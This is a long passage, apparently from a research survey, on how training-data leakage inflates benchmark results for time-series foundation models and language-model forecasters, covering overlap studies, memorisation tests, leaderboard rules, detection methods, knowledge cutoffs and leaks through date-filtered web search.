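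Some models are pretrained on data that others use for testing. Lag-Llama and Timer used the Australian Electricity Demand dataset for pretraining, Moirai used part of it for training and part for testing, and Chronos and TimesFM used it as a zero-shot test. Lag-Llama's pretraining data also included the ETT electricity transformer data, a common zero-shot test.

Developers can easily miss such overlaps, because archives rename, rescale and resample the data they copy.

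| Dataset | Relation to other datasets |
|---|---|
| Elecdemand, in the Monash archive | part of Australian Electricity Demand, divided by 1,000 |
| ECL, in the Informer collection | the same source as "Electricity" in the Autoformer and Monash collections |
| Solar, in GIFT-Eval | the Alabama part of the US solar data in Chronos's training corpus, at mostly different time intervals |
| Ride-share trips of 2015, in Monash and GluonTS | different data (Lyft in one, Uber in the other), although both archives cite the same source |

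A search by name would miss the first three overlaps and report a false one in the last row. A search for identical values would miss Elecdemand, because of the scaling, and much of the solar data, because of the different intervals. TimesFM's developers may also have missed an overlap, since an hourly traffic dataset appears in both the model's pretraining data and the benchmark results they reported.

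### Evidence that leakage lowers errors

Some published comparisons included leaked data by accident. In one benchmark, TimesFM and two other models had trained on three of the test datasets. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues report that the squared errors of these models on those datasets were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models without the leak. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so these figures are presumably shares of the smaller error, which would make the reductions 32% to 65%. On the datasets without a known leak, the best foundation model led by 0.3% to 14%. The difference suggests that the leak helped, but foundation models may simply suit the leaked datasets better.

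A better test is to train the same kind of model with and without the leaked data. Aksu and colleagues did this for Moirai. The released versions had been trained on an archive that overlaps with GIFT-Eval, so the researchers trained new versions on a corpus without the overlap. The table gives some CRPS results for the largest version, divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error.

| Dataset | Horizon | Released model, with leak | Retrained model |
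|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, every 5 minutes | short | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Seattle traffic, every 5 minutes | medium | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Seattle traffic, every 5 minutes | long | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Seattle traffic, daily | short | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| M_DENSE traffic, hourly | long | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| M_DENSE traffic, daily | short | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| SZ_TAXI, every 15 minutes | long | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Restaurant data | short | 0.30 | 0.30 |

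The released model has about half the error of the retrained one in some rows and no advantage in others. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues averaged the percentage errors, measured relative to the seasonal naive forecast, over the four series types that have all three horizons. The leak lowered the error by 8 points at the short horizon, 15 at the medium and 29 at the long. The reduction was 4 points for the small model, 13 for the base model and 34 for the large model.

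These averages overstate how general the effect is. On the five other series types, which have only a short horizon, the average difference is about zero. About 10 of the 34 points come from one case in which the retrained large model did much worse than the seasonal naive forecast. Some of the published figures for hourly Seattle traffic also repeat those for M_DENSE, probably because of a copying error, although leaving them out hardly changes the averages by horizon. The two corpora also differ in more than the test values, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of memorizing those values from the effect of training on the rest of the same dataset.

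#### Related series

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues describe an example of indirect leakage from an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024. Two models were trained on bus, road and train data and then used to forecast metro ridership, which was not in either model's training data. The first model's training data ended before the metro test period, while the second model's continued through it. The mean absolute error was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, a reduction of 43%. This is close to the most favourable case for leakage, since nearly all the training series were strongly correlated with metro ridership.

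Foundation models train on far more varied data, so Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the related series were a small minority. They trained a small Transformer from scratch on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices and the rest were cash-machine withdrawals and tourism data. The stock data ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other. Both versions excluded the S&P 500, which was the test series. Only about 1,600 of the 205,000 training values contained leaked information.

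| Average error over ten runs | Stock data to 2019 | Stock data to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1 May 2020 | 217 | 190 |
| Rest of the test period | 108.3 | 108.7 |

Around the crash, the leak reduced the error by 12%, and the model with the leak was better in eight of the ten runs. The average gap of 27 index points is between two and three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. After 1 May there was no difference on average, although individual runs ranged from 36% better to 61% worse with the leak. All ten runs cover the same crash, so the experiment shows that a small leak can help but provides little evidence of how often it does.

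A model pretrained on data from 2020 may have learned when that year's stock market crash came, or only that stock indices can fall that fast. Either would be leakage in a forecast dated December 2019, because the 2020 data did not exist yet.

Real training corpora contain similar overlaps. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all draw on a collection that includes pedestrian counts and weather data from Melbourne. The test period for the pedestrian counts is late April 2020, and the weather data extend past it, to May 2021. It is not known whether the weather data improve the pedestrian forecasts.

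### Rain gauges in Chronos's training files

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured direct leakage in Chronos, a released model. Its public training files contain daily rainfall from one group of US weather stations but not from other stations in the same national network. They compared 299 windows from the first group with 300 from the second, all from 2010 to 2014. Each window had 512 days of context and 64 days to forecast. After unit conversion, every daily value in the 299 windows matched the training files.

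The comparison used cross-entropy, a loss that is lower the more probability a model gives to the values that occurred. If training on a window had helped, Chronos should have had a lower loss on the windows in the training files than on the others. All four versions tested, from 20 to 709 million parameters, had a higher loss on them. For the 46-million-parameter version, the average loss was 139.7 on the windows in the training files and 134.7 on the others.

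#### Adjusting for difficulty

The stations in the training files might simply record rain that is harder to forecast, which would hide a benefit from training. This is plausible, because the weather service selected them for long records and even coverage of the country. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each window's difficulty without using a model:

$$d=\frac{\text{average rainfall per day over the 64 days to be forecast}}{\text{average change from one day to the next over the 512 days of context}}$$

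This is the scaled error of a forecast of no rain at all. They then estimated

$$\text{loss}=\alpha+\beta\,m+\gamma\,d+\varepsilon$$

where $m$ is 1 for a window in the training files and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ compares windows of equal difficulty, and a negative value would mean that the model does better on windows it trained on. For the 46-million version, the estimate was +3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The lower end is the largest benefit that the data still allow, and 6.46 is 4.8% of the second group's average loss.

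Across the four versions, this upper limit is 4.8% to 5.2%, or 5.2% to 5.7% after allowing for nearby gauges that record the same storms. A benefit of 4.8% would mean that the model assigns, on average, about 10% more probability to each day's actual value.

The adjustment assumes that the loss rises linearly with $d$, that the two groups overlap in $d$, and that nothing else that affects the loss differs between them. Three other measures of difficulty gave lower limits, from 0.8% to 3.3%.

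Yang and colleagues also ran a check that does not need $d$. They tested five models from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families, whose published lists of training data do not include these stations. All five also had a higher loss on the first group, so the gauges themselves seem to be harder to forecast. Comparing Chronos with these models gives a limit of 5.8%. This check assumes that the same windows are hard for the other models for the same reasons, which is doubtful for TimesFM because its loss follows $d$ much more closely.

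The study was not precise enough to detect a small benefit reliably. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if that benefit was 11.5% or more.

#### Why newer data are a poor control

Yang and colleagues found that it would be misleading to compare Chronos's loss on its training data with its loss on rainfall recorded after its release, which the model cannot have seen. They collected 1,055 windows of this later rainfall, starting in June 2024. The 46-million-parameter version had a loss of 124.4 on them, against 139.7 on windows from its training files. Taken at face value, the 12% higher loss on the training windows would mean that training on a series makes forecasts of it worse.

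But the loss on the new windows was also well below the 134.7 for the earlier windows from the same pool of stations, which were not in the training files either. Simple statistics of the raw data were also enough to distinguish the two periods. The pattern of rainfall had changed, and the change affected the loss about twice as much as the difference between the two original groups. In a field where recent data are harder to forecast, the same comparison would suggest leakage even if there were none.

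The same doubt applies to electricity prices. Pan and Ezzat paired the 2014 competition data with prices from 2025 to limit the risk of leakage. Toto-1.0 was the best foundation model on the 2014 data but was clearly behind Chronos-2 on the 2025 data. Leakage could explain this, but so could changes in the market, as Pan and Ezzat point out.

#### Planted copies

To test how much exposure a model needs to memorise a window, Yang and colleagues continued training six released models on rainfall data into which they had inserted known windows. They inserted each window between 1 and 32 times and trained for ten passes, so each window appeared between 10 and 320 times during training. Some insertions were exact copies, others were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and others were blends with another series. They counted a window as memorised only if the model improved on it more than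 on 400 windows that were not in its training data.

The table gives the lowest number of exposures that had a detectable effect. Figures in brackets come from a second run, which was scored after every pass.

| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 (8) | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 10 (9) | 40 (16) | 20 (24) |
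| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | none | none | none |

Chronos's original training probably included each day of these rainfall records about once in unmixed form. The chance that it included any particular 576-day window in full was about 1 in 550. This would explain why training on the gauges made no visible difference.

The inserted copies made up 19% of the training data and appeared repeatedly at the very end of training. A model has much less opportunity to memorise a window in real pretraining, so the thresholds there are probably higher, though the experiment cannot confirm this. Each result is based on only ten windows, so the experiment also cannot rule out a modest effect from a single exposure.

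### How far the findings conflict

Error fell by half on Seattle traffic, while the benefit on rain gauges was at most about 5%. The experiments mostly measure different things, so these results are less contradictory than they look.

The Madrid and S&P 500 experiments concern indirect leakage. In the rain study, indirect leakage affects both groups of windows, because Chronos also trained on weather reconstructions for the same days and on data from gauges that recorded the same storms. Comparing the two groups cancels this shared advantage, so the study's 5% limit does not cover indirect leakage.

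The Moirai experiment removed entire datasets from the training data, so the retrained model lost any familiarity with Seattle's roads as well as any memory of the test values. The two groups of rain gauges, by contrast, are about equally familiar to Chronos. Traffic also repeats from day to day much more than rain does, so training on data from a particular road can improve forecasts more than training on data from a particular gauge.

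The two studies roughly agree on the small version of Moirai, the only version both tested. It gained only 4 points from leaked data in the earlier experiment and memorised nothing in the study by Yang and colleagues. Moirai seems to show the sharpest conflict between the studies because it gained most from leaked data in the earlier experiment, but Yang and colleagues could not test the large version, which did not train stably at any learning rate they tried.

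The studies also use different error measures. On the rain data, about 73% of days are dry, so Chronos's median forecast is usually zero. The smallest version had the same MASE as each larger version on at least 97% of windows, so a benefit from leakage could hardly have appeared in MASE. The 5% limit applies to cross-entropy, which forecasting leaderboards don't report.

Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more susceptible to test data in their training. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues expect large foundation models to be more susceptible than their small Transformer. The Moirai results and the planted copies support this. After 20 exposures, the large Chronos had memorised eight of ten planted windows and the smaller one four. On the rain gauges, however, the estimated gap did not change with model size over a 35-fold range. The greater capacity of larger models to memorise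 may matter only after several exposures.

Even an effect of 5% could matter on a leaderboard. Suppose a model has a skill score of 42.6% on 100 tasks, and leakage lowers its error by 5% on ten of them. Its score rises by

$$0.574\times\left(1-0.95^{0.1}\right)\approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 points, almost the whole gap between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 on fev-bench. If leakage halved the error on those ten tasks, the score would rise by almost 4 points.

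### The same series at another frequency

Chronos was trained on Alabama's solar output at five-minute intervals, and GIFT-Eval tests models on the same output at ten-minute intervals. Researchers disagree on whether this is leakage. Shchur and colleagues do not count it as leakage, and fev-bench asks developers to report an overlap only if the training and test data have the same frequency.

One argument for this rule is that data sampled at different frequencies show different patterns. A context window of 512 steps covers less than two days of five-minute data but 17 months of daily data, so patterns learned from the first may not help a model forecast the second. The rule also means that developers don't have to trace every resampled copy in their training data.

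Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues argue that training a model on a test series at a different frequency should count as indirect leakage. The two versions remain highly correlated when matched by date, and foundation models are supposed to detect a trend or season at any resolution. If they can do that, they can also match a test series to a version of it at another frequency in their training data.

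The argument for counting them is stronger, at least when the training data cover the test period. Hourly values determine the daily total exactly, so a model trained on them has had access to the answer. Weekly totals contain much less information about single hours, but they still include information from after the forecast origin. None of these studies measured how much a model gains from this. The planted near-duplicates are the closest evidence, and only TimesFM clearly benefited from them. fev-bench's exemption may therefore give some models an advantage but not others.

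### Self-reporting, and what to do with a leaked task

Most benchmarks rely on developers to report what they trained on. fev-bench requires them to state for each task whether any part of the dataset was in the training data. Shchur and colleagues consider this the only practical option for a public benchmark, because detecting leakage automatically is an unsolved research problem. They add that developers of models with public weights already publish the necessary information. Self-reporting fails if developers' lists of training datasets are incomplete or if an archive has renamed the data. It also misses indirect leakage, since developers report only whether they trained on the test dataset itself.

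If a developer reports an overlap and the organiser drops the task for that model alone, the ranking can reverse. In this example, model A trained on task 1 and model B on task 3. The numbers are the errors each model would have without leakage, divided by those of the seasonal naive forecast.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.40 (leaked) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
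| Task 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 (leaked) | 0.95 |

A is better than B on every task. The next table shows their geometric mean errors under four rules.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks, if nothing had leaked | 0.63 | 0.74 | A |
| Drop each model's own leaked task | 0.80 | 0.67 | B |
| Keep only the task that is clean for both | 0.80 | 0.90 | A |
| Replace leaked results with C's | 0.71 | 0.75 | A |

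Dropping tasks separately for A and B puts B ahead because A's average loses the task with the lowest errors, while B's loses one with high errors. The two averages then cover different sets of tasks.

Keeping only the tasks that no model trained on avoids this, but leaves few tasks when there are many models. If 20 models had each trained on a random tenth of 100 tasks, only about 12 tasks would remain. Comparing models in pairs would leave about 81 tasks for each pair. But each pair would have its own set of tasks, so model A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

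fev-bench keeps all tasks and replaces a leaked result with another model's score, as in the last row. This preserves the set of tasks and removes any direct benefit from the leak. The cost is that part of a model's score no longer describes that model. A strong model loses by the replacement and a weak one gains, so their scores move closer together. The order can still change if the substitute is poor. If C's error on task 1 were 0.70, A would score 0.77 and fall behind B. Replacement works well for a few leaked tasks but becomes misleading when there are many, so a leaderboard should show how many results it has replaced for each model.

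### Detecting training data from the outside

Li and colleagues developed TSFMAudit to check for exposure without relying on the developers. It fine-tunes a model briefly on a dataset and observes how the model adapts. They expect a model that has already trained on the data to reduce its loss quickly while its parameters move little. If $\ell_t$ is the loss after $t$ passes and $w_t$ is how far the parameters have moved, the efficiency of the adaptation is

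$$a_t=\frac{\ell_0-\ell_t}{\ell_0\,w_t}$$

A high value may also mean that the dataset is easy. TSFMAudit therefore compares the model with four reference methods that were not pretrained on time series. A logistic regression combines the comparisons into a score, with a threshold set high enough that no clean dataset used for calibration is flagged.

Li and colleagues tested the detection method on six models and 137 datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on exposed datasets and its accuracy on clean ones, was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Using the model's initial loss alone gave 0.53. The true figure is uncertain because the labels come from the developers' documentation, so a dataset that a model trained on counts as clean if the developers didn't document its use.

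They then applied TSFMAudit to TIME, a benchmark of 50 datasets collected after the six models' release. TSFMAudit cleared 292 of the 300 model-dataset pairs. This confirms that it seldom raises a false alarm, but it is little evidence that TIME is clean, because a detector that flags almost nothing would also clear nearly every pair. If TSFMAudit clears clean datasets equally often elsewhere, a balanced accuracy of 0.60 means that it finds only about a quarter of the exposed datasets.

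Yang and colleagues had no more success on the rain gauges, where four detectors based on the loss did no better than chance. All four did detect exact copies that a model had been trained on 320 times. Yang and colleagues also tried the parameter movement used in TSFMAudit, without the rest of the method, and it did not identify which gauges were in the training files. Detection can therefore support a claim that a model was trained on a dataset if the dataset was repeated many times in training, but a negative result does not show that the dataset was absent.

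### Data the models cannot have seen

Another approach is to keep the test data out of training. Aksu and colleagues published a training corpus of about 230 billion values that does not overlap with GIFT-Eval's test data. If every developer used it, models would differ in design but not in training data, which suits a comparison under the strictest standard of fairness. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues object that such restrictions limit models and that nobody can enforce them. Users choosing between released models also need to know how those models perform, whatever their training data.

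Simulated series, like those in the TimesFM-3 simulation study, avoid the risk that a model has already trained on the test data, because an organiser can generate new ones for every test. However, they cannot show how a model handles the irregularities of real data, and the choice of generating process can favour one method. Some models have also trained on artificial series, about a million in the case of Chronos, so they may do especially well on similar simulations.

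New collections of real data are more representative. TIME's 50 datasets had not been used for testing before, and the 48 tasks in TempusBench come from sources that were absent from every known training corpus when its organisers chose them. This novelty is temporary. As Shchur and colleagues point out, developers of later models can train on TIME, so it will also come to depend on self-reporting. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) adds that if developers keep their training data secret, nobody can rule out an overlap even when a benchmark is new.

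A dataset can also be new to researchers while covering old events. If a city first publishes its 2020 traffic counts in 2026, no existing model has trained on them, so there is no direct leakage. Indirect leakage remains possible because many models have trained on other series that show the effects of the pandemic.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues therefore propose that every test value date from after the last training value of any model in the comparison. This rule prevents both kinds of leakage, whatever the developers trained on, provided they disclose when their data end. It also gives all models the same test period, which avoids comparing old data with new. But each newer model moves the permitted start date forward, so the organiser has to test the older models again, and the test may at first cover only a few weeks. An organiser who cannot rely on developers to disclose their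 dates has to collect the forecasts before the outcomes exist.

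## Language models: text, remembered events and web search

The training cutoff matters even more for language models, because they can learn outcomes from text as well as from time series. A model that never trained on the S&P 500 index may still have trained on news reports of the crash in March 2020. Language models may also receive text in their prompts, and some systems search the web before they forecast. Each of these sources can supply admissible information or cause leakage.

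| Source of information | Admissible | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | written and chosen using only what people knew at the forecast origin | written or chosen by someone who knew the outcome |
| Knowledge from training | facts and patterns from before the origin | outcomes and other events from after it |
| Documents found by search | pages as they stood at the origin | pages updated later, or ranked using later knowledge |

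Finding a report of a planned strike and working out what the strike means for next week's sales both take skill. But if only one method receives the report, its lead comes partly from having more information, even though the report is admissible.

### Early work on numbers alone

Language models first attracted attention as forecasters without any of these extras. In LLMTime (2023), a language model continues a series written out as digits. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMTime as the first work to show that language models can extend a series without training on it. LLMTime's finding that they matched or beat purpose-built forecasting models was surprising at the time.

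Other researchers built forecasters that contain a language model and trained them on numerical data. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Mingtian Tan and co-authors took three such forecasters and either removed the language model or replaced it with a basic attention layer. Accuracy did not fall, and in most cases it improved. These forecasters worked almost entirely from numbers, so the experiment does not show whether a language model can make good use of text.

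### Text that determines the answer

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 71 tasks in which a good forecast depends on accompanying text. Nearly all the tasks use real series, but the researchers wrote the text by hand. Some of the text describes what the series measures, such as solar power output, which implies that the values fall to zero at night. In other tasks the text describes a future event, and the researchers edited the series to match. For example, one text says that a cash machine will be inaccessible on certain days, and withdrawals on those days are set to zero.

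The language model Llama-3.1-405B, prompted with both the numbers and the text, had the lowest average error of all the methods tested. It scored 0.159 on a version of CRPS that gives extra weight to the time steps the text affects. GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank but an error of 0.274, probably because it failed badly on a few tasks.

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* reports a later run of the same benchmark that shows more clearly how much such a lead depends on the text. The table gives MASE for Gemini-2.0-Flash, which received the text, and TimesFM-2.5, which did not.

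| What the text describes | Gemini-2.0-Flash, with text | TimesFM-2.5, numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Future events | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Related variables | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Permanent features of the series | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| The series' past | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Causes | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Gemini's error is less than half of TimesFM's when Gemini is given text about future events. TimesFM is slightly more accurate when Gemini's text is about the past or about causes, even though TimesFM receives no text. Gemini's advantage comes mainly from information about the forecast horizon.

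If the text states that a cash machine will be closed from Tuesday to Thursday, the forecaster only has to predict zeros for those days. This tests whether a model can follow an instruction, and a numerical model fails because it never receives the instruction. The text is also certain to be right because the researchers made the series agree with it, whereas a real cash machine might reopen early.

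Ashok and colleagues found that language models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often explained correctly how a text should affect a forecast but then failed to apply the explanation. They asked each model for its explanation before the forecast and compared it with reference answers that people had checked. They counted a forecast as improved if the text cut the error by at least half in the affected period.

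### Real text

TimesX, the benchmark introduced in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, uses unedited series and text about real events. Its 190 series are weekly Google search volumes, daily commodity prices and daily exchange rates. Each comes with a short description, a list of upcoming holidays, a summary of related series and up to ten dated news events. The models forecast 12 steps from the previous 96. The table gives MASE divided by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast.

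| Method | Text? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the TimesFM-2.5 and Gemini-2.0-Flash forecasts | Gemini only | 0.619 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.643 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | no | 0.645 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | yes | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 0.708 |
| TimesFM-2.5, revised by code that Gemini wrote | yes | 0.713 |

On Context is Key, Gemini is much more accurate than TimesFM, and having Gemini write code to revise TimesFM's forecast works even better. On TimesX, the order of the three methods is reversed, though TimesFM's lead over Gemini is under 1%, too small to call it the better forecaster. Revising TimesFM's forecast with code raises the error by 11%. A news report seldom states how much a series will change, so the code has no simple edit to make. Averaging Gemini's forecasts with TimesFM's gives the lowest error, so Gemini's forecasts are still useful.

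The near-tie also depends on the mix of series. TimesFM ranks above Gemini in 11 of the 12 groups of search volumes but below it in six of the seven groups of prices and exchange rates. Three of the people who worked on TimesX also helped develop TimesFM.

Much of what TimesX supplies as text could have been supplied as numbers. With only the description, Gemini's error was 0.787. Adding dates and holidays cut it to 0.670. Adding news events alone did not reduce it further (0.674), but adding both news events and the summary of related series cut it to 0.650. Most of the improvement came from dates and holidays, which many numerical methods can take as covariates. TimesX did not test a numerical method with these covariates.

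The way TimesX selects its news events could also leak information. An automated system finds the peaks in each three-month block of a series and searches for events until it has explained 90% of the peaks or reached a limit on attempts. Only events announced before the forecast origin go into the prompt. But an event announced just before the origin may be in the collection because a peak followed it, and including it would hint to the model that the event mattered. In a manual check of 50 events, 49 had the right date or one slightly too late, but correct dates do not rule out this kind of selection.

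### Newer models

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared newer language models with TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. The table gives average absolute errors for forecasts three days ahead on standardised data.

| Model | Event text? | Weather, hourly | Weather, daily highs and lows | Electricity, hourly | Electricity, daily highs and lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 0.808 | 1.016 | 0.484 | 0.926 |
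| Claude Opus 5 | yes | 0.639 | 0.707 | 0.423 | 0.753 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 0.810 | 1.036 | 0.571 | 1.057 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.486 | 0.815 |
| TimesFM-3 | no | 0.699 | 1.035 | 0.491 | 1.015 |
| Chronos-2 | no | 0.693 | 1.032 | 0.474 | 1.014 |

When all four models are given only numbers, Chronos-2 is the most accurate on both hourly tasks. With text, Claude Opus 5 has the lowest error in every column, while Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes both numerical models only on daily highs and lows.

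However, the text includes published forecasts. One item is from a winter weather advisory that predicted freezing drizzle by the afternoon, and another projects that California's solar output will exceed 10 gigawatts from a given Friday. TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 received no weather forecasts in any form, although both accept covariates. Claude Opus 5's 8% lead over Chronos-2 on hourly weather therefore comes from comparing a model that had weather forecasts with one that had none. All the models also had only the previous 14 days of data, which is very little history for a numerical model predicting daily highs and lows.

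Repeating the last price beat every other method on stock and commodity prices, whether or not the method used text. TimesX doesn't include this baseline, so Gemini's better ranks on its price series are weak evidence of skill.

### Outcomes remembered from training

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff is about June 2024 for both Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. TimesX compared errors before and after that date on 120 series of search volumes, using the same prompts and forecasting set-up.

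| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 | about 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 | 2% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 1% |

Gemini is 9% more accurate than TimesFM before the cutoff and 4% less accurate after it. A benchmark that used only older data would have ranked Gemini above TimesFM, even though TimesFM is the better choice for forecasting today.

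The two numerical models serve as a control. As the rainfall study showed, newer data can be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage. If search volumes had become much harder to forecast after June 2024, the errors of TimesFM and Moirai should have risen too. Those errors barely changed, so a change in difficulty probably explains little of the increase in the language models' errors.

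This reasoning assumes that neither numerical model was trained on data from the test periods. The TimesX researchers infer this from published descriptions of the training data. The reasoning also assumes that the later period was no harder for methods that read text. News events may have been less informative after June 2024, which would affect Gemini but not TimesFM.

The language models' background knowledge also becomes outdated. A model with a 2024 cutoff that forecasts searches in 2025 may lack basic facts about a new product that were widely known at the forecast origin. Part of the 12% to 15% increase could therefore occur because the model lacks knowledge it was allowed to use. Two averages cannot separate this effect from memory of outcomes, but plotting errors by month would help. Errors should jump at the cutoff if the model had remembered outcomes, and rise gradually if its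 knowledge was ageing.

Tan and colleagues report a much larger effect for stock trends. On average, the models performed 147% better on data from January 2023 to June 2024, before their cutoffs, than on recent data. Markets also differed between the two periods, so this figure does not measure memory alone.

#### How reliable is a cutoff date?

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers publish cutoff dates to guide users and do not guarantee that the model has no later information. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about later events. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This is not conclusive, because in October the press had already discussed a possible November meeting, and the date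 could have been a guess.

A model's release date strictly limits which events can inform its forecasts, provided that the developer doesn't later add new facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing only on data from after the release date, or from a few months after the stated knowledge cutoff. TimesX leaves no such gap for Gemini-2.0-Flash, since its main test starts on 1 July 2024.

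LEAF's weather data end in February 2026, the month of Claude Opus 4.6's documentation. Claude Opus 5 came later, so it would fail the release-date rule. Without text, its hourly weather error was almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so there is no obvious sign that it remembered the weather. It was clearly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on electricity, which could be due to either ability or memory.

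#### Models trained only on older text

A language model trained only on text from before a fixed date cannot have memorised later events. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve small language models this way, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The researchers had the models rate company news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price, then checked how well the ratings predicted the next day's return.

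When a model from the previous year rated each year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure was 0.330, 17% more, when the 2024 model rated the headlines from all years. All twelve models have the same size and about the same amount of training data, so knowledge of later events probably accounts for much of the difference. The 2024 model also did slightly better than the oldest one on general language tests, so part of the difference may come from greater ability.

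He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a similar series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. None of the models could name a president elected after its cutoff. In a trading test based on news, one of them had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary language model. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability is genuine. The rest reflects both leakage and differences in ability, because an ordinary model of similar size had trained on 31 times as much text.

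These models can show that leakage matters, but they are far too small to stand in for the language models in TimesX or LEAF. Neither team tested them on numerical series.

#### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Instructing a model to use only information from before the forecast origin would be much easier but is unreliable, as Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*. When asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015, leading models still mentioned Elon Musk's later purchase of the company.

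The amount of leakage depended on the wording and position of the instruction. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and an instruction placed before the question led to less than the same one placed after it. A model that could check the date of each fact should not be so sensitive to phrasing. Larger models did not leak less. Training two models to criticise answers that broke the time limit reduced leakage by 42 and 38 percentage points, but the later knowledge remains in their parameters.

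Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured leakage in the reasons models gave for their forecasts. They split each explanation into claims, dated the claims, and weighted them by their influence on the forecast. When the models were told only to respect the date, 1.0% to 5.2% of the weighted reasoning used later information, depending on the model. On control questions resolved after every model's cutoff, the figure was 0.2% to 0.6%. This method can miss leakage, because a model may use a remembered outcome and give other reasons for its answer.

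### Documents found by search

When Zhang and colleagues added web search with a date filter, leakage on the control questions rose to 17–19%. The models could not have remembered the outcomes of those questions, so nearly all of this leakage came from the search results.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested date filters on about 390 forecasting questions. They set each search engine to return only pages from before the question opened. On Google, at least one page contained major information from after that date for 71% of questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

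The filter can fail in several ways. One page about North Korean missiles dated from 2017, but its owners had added launches up to 2023. An old article can have a sidebar with new headlines. Some pages carry the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war implies that there was none by 2024.

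To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. They evaluated its probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
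| Pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Pages with major later information or the answer | 0.108 |

The large apparent gain from search came entirely from pages that leaked the answer. These 93 questions include only ones with at least one such page, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The same language model judged which pages leaked and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way in both roles.

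Search remains unfair even after the leaking pages are removed, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

#### Recording the search results in advance

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided both problems in *ForecastGym* by recording search results while the questions were still open. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they sent queries on 150 prediction-market questions to four search services and stored the results. After the outcomes were known, they had language models forecast from the stored pages.

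Tao and colleagues also repeated some searches after 60 of the questions had been settled, this time with date filters. The table shows how often the results revealed the outcome and how accurately Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast using them.

| Search results | Outcomes revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, later search with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
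| Serper, later search with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Exa, later search with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

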